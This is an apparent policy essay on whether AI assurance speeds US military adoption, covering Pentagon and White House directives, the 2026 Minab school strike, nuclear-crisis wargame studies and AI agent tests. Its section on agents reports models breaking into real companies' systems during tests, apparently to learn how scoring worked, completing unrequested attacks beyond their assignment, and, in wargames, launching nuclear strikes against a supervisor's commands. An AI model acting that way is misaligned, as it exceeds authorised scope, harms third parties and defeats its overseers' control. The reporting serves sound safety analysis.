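The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Kathleen Hicks signed as deputy secretary in June 2022, presents this work as a military advantage. Courtney quotes its description of responsible AI as a "force multiplier". It groups its tasks under six headings, including "warfighter trust". Hicks also rejected the idea that a "simple 'ethical review'" before purchase or a final checklist item before fielding would be enough. Developers were supposed to gather evidence as they built, which should leave less to dispute at the end.

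Breaking Defense's *‘Responsible speed’* (2022) takes its title from Michael Horowitz's phrase for combining responsibility with speed. It reports that, a month into his Pentagon job, he said attention to ethics and strategic stability would make the US stronger. He added, "We just can't let that stop us from being faster," which suggests he did not think such work always saved time.

Hicks made the same pairing for years. When she unveiled the 2023 adoption strategy, she spoke of integrating AI "responsibly and at speed" (Department of Defense, 2023). Inside Defense reported that in February 2024 she told a technology and defense industry audience that the Pentagon did not have "the luxury of choosing one or the other". She used almost the same words that October in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*, where she also said that responsible-AI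 work had made the department's AI "more resilient and effective than ever". The Pentagon may need both speed and safety, but that does not show that one produces the other.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued on October 24, extended the approach to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment. Its full title includes both using AI for national security and fostering its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". A companion governance framework banned a few uses, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess risks, test under realistic conditions and monitor the system afterward. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would impede critical operations.

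On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says Biden's version "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". But Trump's replacement has its own "assurance" pillar, which requires agencies to adopt AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what "governable" meant in 2020.

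Commentators have read the new memorandum in opposite ways. Writing for CFR, Horowitz found "more continuity than change". In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, said the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, while the Arms Control Association sees the administration becoming more cautious. They disagree partly because the Arms Control Association compares Trump with his own earlier hands-off policy, while Small Wars Journal compares him with Biden. On testing, the memorandum's text supports Horowitz, though he questions whether this White House will carry it out.

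The older documents have had different fates.

| Document | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Ethical principles (2020) | No public withdrawal has come to light, though Hegseth has redefined "responsible AI" |
| Responsible AI pathway (2022) | No public withdrawal has come to light |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 revision) | In force; Trump ordered an update |
| Manual on testing AI-enabled systems (2024) | Courtney treats it as current policy in April 2026; Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive what statute does not require |
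| National security memorandum and framework (2024) | Rescinded June 2026 |
| Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | Law; assessment framework due June 2027 |
| Assurance pillar of Trump's memorandum (2026) | In force |

In March 2026 the Department of the Air Force still listed the 2022 pathway and the 2024 framework among its public strategy documents. This is weak evidence that anyone was applying them, because official web pages are often out of date, and this one mistakenly credits the framework to the Treasury. Trump also ordered a governance policy for national security systems by early September 2026, and standard testing methods and a joint assurance strategy by early October. It is unclear how much of this the agencies have finished. White House officials review the testing methods before publication, and some of the methods may stay classified.

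### Operators use what they trust

The case for assurance as a source of speed rests on four mechanisms, and each would leave different traces.

The most familiar reason is trust. Operators who distrust a tool will ignore it or redo its work by hand, so it can be widely deployed without saving anyone time. Good test results on the operators' own tasks could persuade them to rely on it. In *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), a conversation with Gregory Allen at CSIS, Horowitz said that nobody would want to field a system that a commander doesn't trust, and that a weapon that "isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work".

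But people often trust a machine for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Patriot crews trusted their system this way, and few of GenAI.mil's first million users could have known how well it handled their kind of work. People may use a system because they were ordered to, or out of habit or convenience, so high usage doesn't prove that assurance is working.

A fair trial would give the same tool to similar units and tell only half of them how it had performed on each kind of task. The informed units would also practice on cases where the tool is wrong. If assurance builds useful trust, they should rely on the tool more where it tested well and less where it tested badly, and spend less time checking it overall. If they use it more for everything, the test results have increased their use of the tool without helping them judge when to rely on it.

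The Pentagon does not seem to have published such a trial. Courtney counts programs "ultimately rejected by operators" after inadequate testing among the costs of the present system, but doesn't name any or say how many there were. The abandoned air traffic control system of the 1990s is a real example, but controllers' distrust only partly explains its failure.

### Clear rules spare case-by-case argument

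If officials don't know what the rules allow, they may argue over each project or never propose it. Horowitz told CSIS that before the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, some people inside the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, either in general or with particular characteristics. The directive had never prohibited them, so rewriting it could remove this obstacle without weakening any safeguard.

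This is the most convincing of the four mechanisms, because it starts from an identified mistake and doesn't depend on assumptions about how operators think. If the revision helped, program offices should have proposed more autonomous weapons after January 2023, and lawyers should have needed less time to classify each one, but there seems to be no public data on either.

The directive also shows that a clear rule can be slow to satisfy. Horowitz called its two rounds of senior review "a huge bureaucratic lift". In the same conversation he described Replicator, a program that aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. He evidently saw no conflict between the review and that target, but the target doesn't show that the systems were fielded on time.

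Rules about evidence may save more time than rules about permission. The Pentagon's testers use the term "assurance case" for a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. The services have no common standard for these cases. Courtney wants every model to come with an "AI bill of materials" that lists its training data, software components, licenses and test results. A second service adopting the model could then start from the first one's evidence. The department could measure the benefit by comparing how long the second approval takes with and without the bill of materials.

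### Early testing avoids withdrawal and rework

Branko Ruzic makes the boldest version of this argument in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He expects program managers to ask whether more testing would leave them too slow to match an adversary, and he answers no, "because the alternative is slower". He argues that a few weeks of hostile testing would prevent a friendly-fire incident that could halt operations for months and damage confidence for years.

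Ruzic wants testers to try to fool a model before it reaches combat and to have the authority to block its deployment. They would spoof its sensors and show it allied vehicles that resemble the enemy's. In his example, a model labels a coalition partner's Soviet-era T-72 tank hostile with 89 percent confidence because most of the T-72s in its training data belonged to adversaries. Testers can look for that mistake before deployment, when it is much easier to correct and does not endanger the partner's crew.

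His account is better evidence that assurance can save time than that it generally does. He does not say how many rushed systems later had to stop, or how many tested ones did not. In his historical case, Patriot, the problem was more a failure to act on test results than a lack of tests. He also calls the cost of a testing program a rounding error, but elsewhere admits that test data covering a coalition's full range of equipment is "expensive and time-consuming" to build.

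To show this mechanism, researchers would have to follow programs until the tool was in stable use, counting every pause and redesign. The date of first fielding is the wrong measure, since a program that skips testing will nearly always field sooner. Researchers would also have to account for how well each program is managed. A well-run program may test early and finish early because it has good engineers, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute its speed to the testing.

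### Allies can connect to systems they can verify

Coalition members share radar tracks, target lists and sometimes control of weapons. An ally that can't tell how an American model treats its vehicles has good reason to keep its forces off the network. Ruzic points to Project Nexus, a £19.7 million British cloud system that combines sensor data from NATO partners for air operations. An error in one partner's model could reach every other partner through such a system.

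US officials have usually supported this claim by citing a diplomatic document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington launched at The Hague in February 2023. Hicks said in October 2024 that almost 60 countries, including the US, had endorsed it. The endorsements show broad agreement on good behavior, but not that any ally connected a system sooner, because endorsing the declaration gives nobody access to a model's test results.

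Better evidence would be how long an ally takes to approve a connection with and without American test results, and how often it accepts those results instead of repeating the tests. The gains would probably be modest. Test data may be classified, and a vendor's license may limit who can see or use the model. The US services don't have to accept one another's test results, and a foreign navy has little reason to accept them more readily. Any time saved would mainly benefit coalition operations, so an American unit using a tool alone could pay for the verification and save no time.

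### A test in months

Whether assurance saves time in a given program depends on how often it prevents a failure and how long that failure would have taken to put right. It saves time if

*A* < (*p* − *q*) × *D*

Here *A* is the number of months that assurance adds, *p* is the chance of a serious failure without it, *q* is the chance with it, and *D* is the number of months lost to such a failure. The earlier comparison of delay and error covered the value of everything a failure might destroy, including lives, but this one covers only time.

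The following figures are an illustration and describe no actual program.

| Case | Months added (*A*) | Chance of failure | Months a failure costs (*D*) | Expected months saved | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly failure | 3 | Falls from 40% to 10% | 12 | 3.6 | Saves 0.6 months |
| Cheaper failure | 3 | Falls from 40% to 10% | 6 | 1.8 | Loses 1.2 months |
| Cheaper failure, three services share the work | 1 each | Falls from 40% to 10% | 6 | 1.8 | Saves 0.8 months each |
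| Costly failure, weak test | 3 | Falls from 40% to 30% | 12 | 1.2 | Loses 1.8 months |

With the numbers in the first two rows, assurance takes as much time as it saves when a failure causes a ten-month delay. Courtney's complaint about repeated evaluations matters because, as the third row shows, the same three months of work that lose time for one service save time when three services accept each other's results.

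Averages also don't show how the saving would look to Pentagon officials. Of ten programs like the one in the first row, six would have succeeded without assurance, so each loses three months without benefiting. One fails even with assurance. Assurance spares the other three a year's delay, but nobody can tell afterward which three they were. Officials see a delay on all ten programs and can't identify the ones that benefited, so they may underestimate how much time assurance saves.

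An official who puts speed first can use the same formula to argue for shorter tests. If a force can switch off a faulty model within minutes and return to the old procedure, a failure causes little delay and a long test is harder to justify. Ruzic himself wants commanders to have the authority to switch models off, with manual backups ready. That precaution is sensible, but it weakens his claim that testing is always the faster route. *D* could still be years if a failure leads an ally to withdraw from joint operations.

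### Evidence from programs and audits

The Pentagon does not publish these quantities, and there is little evidence on the general claim. The advocates' best example is the command-and-control effort that Plumb and Horowitz praise, but they do not compare it with a similar program that lacked safeguards. The engineers' close contact with users might explain the effort's pace even if the responsible-AI work contributed nothing.

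Audits provide limited evidence on whether assurance makes adoption faster. Courtney reports that in 2023 GAO found no Pentagon guidance defining outcomes or AI-specific performance measures for its AI work. The department agreed with the recommendation to fix this but had not acted on it that year. Without such measures, it is hard to tell whether the 2022 pathway sped up adoption. GAO has since found that AI projects don't always follow the responsible-AI guidelines, and the guidelines can't have affected the speed of projects that ignored them. GAO's support for early testing is relevant, but it is based on leading practices in product development, not on a comparison of military AI programs. No public survey seems to link operators' trust in a military AI tool to its test record.

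The opposite claim, that responsible-AI rules held adoption back, is no better supported. Trump says in his memorandum that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", but he gives no example or estimate of the time lost. Biden's memorandum was still nominally in force when the Pentagon signed its awards with four frontier AI companies in July 2025 and when Hegseth opened GenAI.mil that December, so it did not prevent rapid adoption. But officials may have been ignoring it by then, in which case those months are weak evidence of its effect.

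Submarine safety is a popular comparison because the results were good. The USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it recover from flooding. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

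SUBSAFE is good evidence that strict assurance can prevent disasters, though not that it makes adoption faster. It offers some support for the trust mechanism, because the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive until they were certified, so assurance let crews use more of their boats' capabilities. SUBSAFE also covers a narrow set of parts, which keeps the work manageable. But an approved valve stays much the same for years, while a vendor may replace an AI model several times in one year, so the Pentagon would have to renew evidence about a model far more often.

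Civil aviation is a clearer example of how long a failure can keep a system out of use. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. US regulators grounded the model for about 20 months. If a three-month review would have lowered the chance of such a grounding by more than 15 percentage points, it would have saved time on average. But groundings of that length are rare. If the review lowered the chance from 3 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent about 12 days of grounding on average. The review would then take more time than it saved, but it would still be worth doing to protect the people on board.

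### Process that grows without improving systems

Even people who favor assurance worry about how much paperwork it generates. The 2022 pathway has more than 60 lines of effort, according to the CDAO. When Hicks described the department's progress in 2024, she listed new strategies, guidelines, guardrails, toolkits and apps. An office can produce all of these without reducing any model's mistakes. The danger, shown in the last row of the illustrative table, is that a three-month process that catches little takes as long as one that catches a lot.

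A long list of tasks isn't proof of waste, because one shared toolkit could replace dozens that separate offices would have written. A fairer measure is how often a step changes what somebody decides or builds. Courtney proposes a new joint certification board and, as a safeguard, would return its authority to the services if it missed its own published deadlines during its first 18 months. He also wants automatic approval for low-risk tools that pass their checks. He offers no cost estimate and calls that a limitation, so it is unclear whether the board would save more work than it created.

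### Learning from field use

Another objection is that real users find problems that no tester would think of. Mike Brown, the outgoing head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, argued in 2022 that program managers should have incentives to be fast instead of compliant. According to Breaking Defense, he thought this would cause more failures, but that the department could treat them as experiments and learn from them. Heidi Shyu, then the under secretary for research and engineering, said of the incentives at the time, "if you fail… your career is dead".

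From September 2021, the Navy's Task Force 59 deployed commercial drone boats around the Middle East with software to detect unusual activity, deliberately bypassing the normal buying process. Courtney credits it with dramatically shortening the time between a need and a technical solution. A surveillance boat that misses a smuggler does limited harm and can go out again the next day with better software. In that setting, the Navy probably learned more from using the boats at sea than it would have from months of trials ashore.

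But a force learns from field use only if somebody notices the errors, and the Army failed to notice Patriot's after 1991. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI requires programs to detect and track changes in performance after fielding, which is also a form of assurance. Courtney points out that the monthly reports under Hegseth's strategy focus on new tools, not on fielded ones that are getting worse. He proposes automatic monitoring and quarterly joint reviews, with users' observations going directly to developers. The sensible approach is to test before fielding for failures that would be unacceptable in use, and to find the rest by monitoring fielded systems.

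### Safeguards that do cost time

The most serious objection comes from people who value safeguards for reasons other than speed. They argue that officials who defend testing because it speeds up adoption have accepted speed as the measure of success. Those officials then have little basis for defending a safeguard that slows adoption.

Some protections will always slow adoption. A ban on letting AI replace human judgment in decisions to use nuclear weapons rules out that use, so it can't speed it up. Legal review of a new weapon may take weeks even if it finds nothing wrong. Limits on domestic surveillance exist partly to prevent the government from doing certain things efficiently. An official who had defended all of these as aids to speed would have no answer when a colleague produced a faster process without them.

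Advocates can reply that they argue from speed to reach people who want speed, and that doing so doesn't commit them to dropping their other arguments. Horowitz generally kept these arguments separate. In 2022 he said that attention to ethics reflects American norms and values, and in 2024 he called the commitment to the law of war "ironclad", without making it conditional on time. The accountability pillar of Trump's memorandum similarly says that national security uses of AI "must always be consistent with" civil liberties and constitutional protections, and nothing in the text makes this depend on the pace of adoption.

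The reply works only if officials say on what grounds they are defending each safeguard. Hicks doesn't do this when she says that the Pentagon needs both speed and safety and can't choose between them. If a check takes three months and saves one, someone has to decide whether what it protects is worth the two-month delay, and her formula doesn't help them decide.

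## How reliable current AI models are in military tasks

A safeguard's value depends partly on how often the AI would fail without it. A single error rate can't be used to judge safeguards across all seven of Hegseth's projects, because a model that writes good memos may be poor at picking targets, and some mistakes are much easier to catch than others.

| Task | A serious error | Who could catch it |
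| --- | --- | --- |
| Document work | A memo cites a rule that does not exist | Any reader who looks the rule up |
| Intelligence summary | The summary omits the one report that contradicts the others | An analyst who goes back to the originals |
| Target nomination | A list of barracks includes a school | Analysts and lawyers, in the days or hours before the strike |
| Planning | A show of force provokes the attack it was supposed to deter | The commander and staff, before they give the order |
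| Autonomous engagement | A weapon attacks the wrong vehicle | Possibly nobody, once someone has activated the weapon |

Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of answers from language models in simulated nuclear crises, although the US government says that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions. Outsiders know much less about the office tools and targeting software that the military uses every day.

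### Office work and intelligence summaries

Fast adoption is easiest to justify for document work, because users can usually spot and fix a faulty draft. It is unclear how often GenAI.mil produces faulty drafts.

Summaries are riskier because people use them to avoid reading the originals. Suppose a summary makes 20 factual statements, each 99 percent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, about 18 percent of such summaries will contain at least one, and an officer who reads five a day will see about one faulty summary a day. Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts, which a suspicious reader can check, because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing.

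A summary can also accurately reflect its sources and still mislead if they are out of date. This seems to have happened on the first day of the war with Iran, with terrible results.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The official account of AI's role is short. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Most other information comes from unnamed officials.

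The main tool was reportedly the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against an operation's goals, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Washington Post reported that Maven also generated and ranked targets. Press reports say Central Command used Claude as well, but it is unclear how much Claude contributed.

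US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people on February 28, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore still listed as a military facility in the data that went into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day.

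Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that several failures combined. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to finalize targets. Some Central Command staff also relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

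Both accounts could be true. Software can meet all its contract's requirements and still make people less careful if they believe it checks something it doesn't. In their 2024 work on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. At Minab, the lack of a warning may have reassured people even though it was no evidence that the intelligence was current.

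The military had also removed people who might have caught the error. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials decided not to involve them in planning. If a proper review takes 30 minutes per target, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or a week of long days for ten people and about three months for one. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised questions about Minab.

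Much of this account still lacks official confirmation.

| Claim | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People had the final say over strikes | Admiral Cooper | Official statement, but it does not say how closely they checked each target |
| US missiles hit the school | Unnamed US officials; UN investigators | The US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Over-reliance on Maven contributed | Unnamed officials who worked on the investigation | Press account of an unreleased report |
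| The US did not do everything feasible to verify the target | UN fact-finding mission | Published finding, not binding |
| An AI system decided by itself to attack the school | No known source | The available reporting does not establish it |

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. This finding concerns the legal duty to verify targets and does not measure how well the software worked.

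Further official findings have been slow to arrive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the full report until after the elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Draft defense bills in both chambers of Congress would press the Pentagon to release it, but no release had been reported by early December. The delay weakens the argument that a force learns by using AI, because units outside the investigation can't learn from a report they haven't seen.

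### Would people have done better?

A defender of military AI can fairly say that the original mistake at Minab was human. Somebody failed to update a database years before the war, and staff working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. Former officials interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) also blamed people rather than AI.

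Earlier mistakes support this view. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified its target.

AI might have prevented the Minab strike. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has already found some. That is an anonymous claim about a vendor's own product, but the idea is sensible because software could do the tedious work of comparing each target file with every later image and note, for thousands of sites.

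The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence that AI is bad at recognizing buildings. It better supports the complaint that the military used the time AI saved to strike more targets sooner instead of checking each one more carefully.

The few public figures suggest that people recognize objects more accurately than military AI does. Livingstone gives Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects as roughly 60 percent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time. Both figures may come from early trials, and the software has probably improved since.

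Software that finds only 60 percent of the targets in the images it scans could still find more targets than people do, because it can scan far more images. Suppose one image in 100 shows a missile launcher. Analysts who have time for 500 images will find about four of the five launchers in them. Software that scans 10,000 images will find about 60 of 100, but it will miss the rest and may produce many false alarms that someone has to check.

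The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has reported that, with Maven and about 20 people, it matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). This is impressive evidence that AI saves labor, but judging its reliability would also require the Pentagon to publish how often each group picked the wrong target.

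### When the human has seconds

Officials often answer worries about AI errors by pointing out that a person approves every strike. The protection this provides depends on how many of the machine's errors that person catches. To catch an error, the person needs information that did not come from the machine and enough time to examine it. An officer who has five seconds and sees only the software's label on a screen can do little more than agree.

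The figures below are invented to show how much this matters.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Wrong targets approved, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80%, with time to check | 10 |
| 5% | 20%, in a hurry | 40 |
| 1% | 80%, with time to check | 2 |
| 1% | 20%, in a hurry | 8 |

In this example, hurrying the reviewer cancels nearly all the benefit of a model that makes one-fifth as many mistakes. If the faster process also handles ten times as many targets, the total number of errors rises sharply despite the better model.

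Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran one of the few experiments on how military personnel respond to AI advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing.

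The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians (the paper gives two sets of rates, 14 against 23 percent and 6.5 against 11.6 percent). On the easier images, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to following wrong advice and better at judging when to trust AI, which is encouraging for the military.

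But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the difference may reflect the cadets' skill at identifying aircraft rather than better judgment about AI. Even the cadets made many mistakes in these rounds, where they had no help from AI.

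The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right in the experiment, although Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' confidence in it as well placed. The result shows that future officers will give weight to claims that a system has been tested, which is useful if the tests were good but dangerous if the Pentagon waived them.

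Two other findings suggest that human checks on AI may weaken as forces speed up and models improve. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2024 experiment in medical pathology, found that reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small and the task was medical, so it is only a hint about combat. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely see a machine fail stop looking for failures, as some Patriot crews did.

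### Planning and escalation

Most research on AI as a planner or adviser concerns crises between states. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up in which 12 newer models gave similar results, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

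Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones behave similarly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

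All-out nuclear war was rare, happening three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made a drastic choice, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into the most extreme one.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under time limits. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, and every time in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result still matters for military planning, because someone who tested the model only without deadlines would have missed how much more often it used these weapons in the other games.

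*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample and a simpler task. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, an AI data company, wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions, and asked eight models each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but they chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 percent.

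These results look very different from Payne's, partly because his games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn would do so in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, if the turns were independent. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the design of his game probably matters too. His models had an opponent to beat, while those in the benchmark only had to recommend one action.

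The benchmark's findings on consistency may matter more to a military planner than its findings on nuclear weapons, because a commander who asked the same question twice could get very different advice. All five runs of the same crisis question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model's recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others.

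The recommendations also varied with the country. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of cases when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. An earlier study by Jensen and others looked at force in general and found almost the opposite pattern, with models most aggressive as the US or Britain. The two studies measured different things, but someone relying on the older result could badly misjudge the newer models. Some of the differences between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear doctrines differ.

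The language of a prompt can affect what a model recommends. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than when they reason in English.

There is good evidence that users can make language models escalate less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are, reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

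Elbaum and Panter's experiment used one model and ten runs per setting, so its results may not apply to larger models. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a model that always recommends doing nothing would get a low escalation score. Still, the CSIS benchmark ran at a high temperature, and a lower temperature would probably have made the models' answers more consistent. But consistent answers aren't always safer. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's crisis scenarios and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

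A short instruction can calm a model or make it more aggressive. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4. The military therefore has to test the model together with its instructions and settings, and test again when someone changes them.

None of this shows that models give worse advice than people, because neither Payne nor the CSIS team gave human players the same problems. Jensen and colleagues point to an older US-China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but the models in it are out of date. These studies also provide little evidence about routine planning, such as scheduling fuel deliveries, where how a model responds to nuclear threats is irrelevant and a staff officer can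 check the arithmetic.

### Agents that exceed their orders

AI agents act directly on computer systems, so their mistakes can take effect before anyone notices them, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice leaves the decision to a person. Hegseth wants agents for office work and battle management, and events in 2026 show what his phrase "imperfect alignment" could mean for them.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency.

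Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The newer model may not have been more inclined to overstep, since a more capable model also completes more of the attacks it starts, but a completed attack does the same harm either way.

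Late in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized. The decision is evidence that even a company that makes money by releasing models quickly can consider an error worse than a delay.

A military version of this failure could be serious even if no weapon is fired. Suppose a command tells an agent to find out which of an enemy's radars are working, and the agent breaks into a civilian telephone company in a neutral country because the company's network has useful data. The agent would have pursued its assigned goal, and its report might be accurate, but it would also have carried out an attack that no commander approved. The Pentagon treats refusals as unreliability, but a refusal at least leaves the commander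 free to try something else.

All of these cases come from tests, and some involved weaker safeguards than a customer would have. A military agent that can read only one database and can't reach the internet has far fewer ways to exceed its orders. But such limits make an agent less useful, and officials who want faster results will be tempted to loosen them.

### Rapid improvement and autonomous weapons

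Evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. By May 2026, METR had recorded at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Supporters of fast adoption can reasonably argue that a study of last year's models underestimates what the military could field now.

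But those figures describe tasks that a model fails half the time. A programmer can accept that rate because they can run the software, see that it doesn't work and ask again, but a military can't undo a strike on the wrong target. Better models probably make fewer mistakes in most tasks, but METR's measure doesn't show how close they are to failing only once in a thousand attempts. The British tests of Astra also suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily stay within its orders.

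Very little of the evidence so far applies to fully autonomous weapons. The software that recognizes a tank through a drone's camera may be a small, specialized program, and how a chatbot handles a nuclear crisis is almost no evidence of how reliable that software is. Amodei and Michael both seem to think full autonomy is not ready, but their views are not measurements of reliability.

AI models are likely to be less accurate in combat than in trials. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, who studied military data for the UN, as saying that a battlefield will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and test a system. Smoke, damage and camouflage all change how a vehicle looks, and the enemy has a strong incentive to disguise it as something else.

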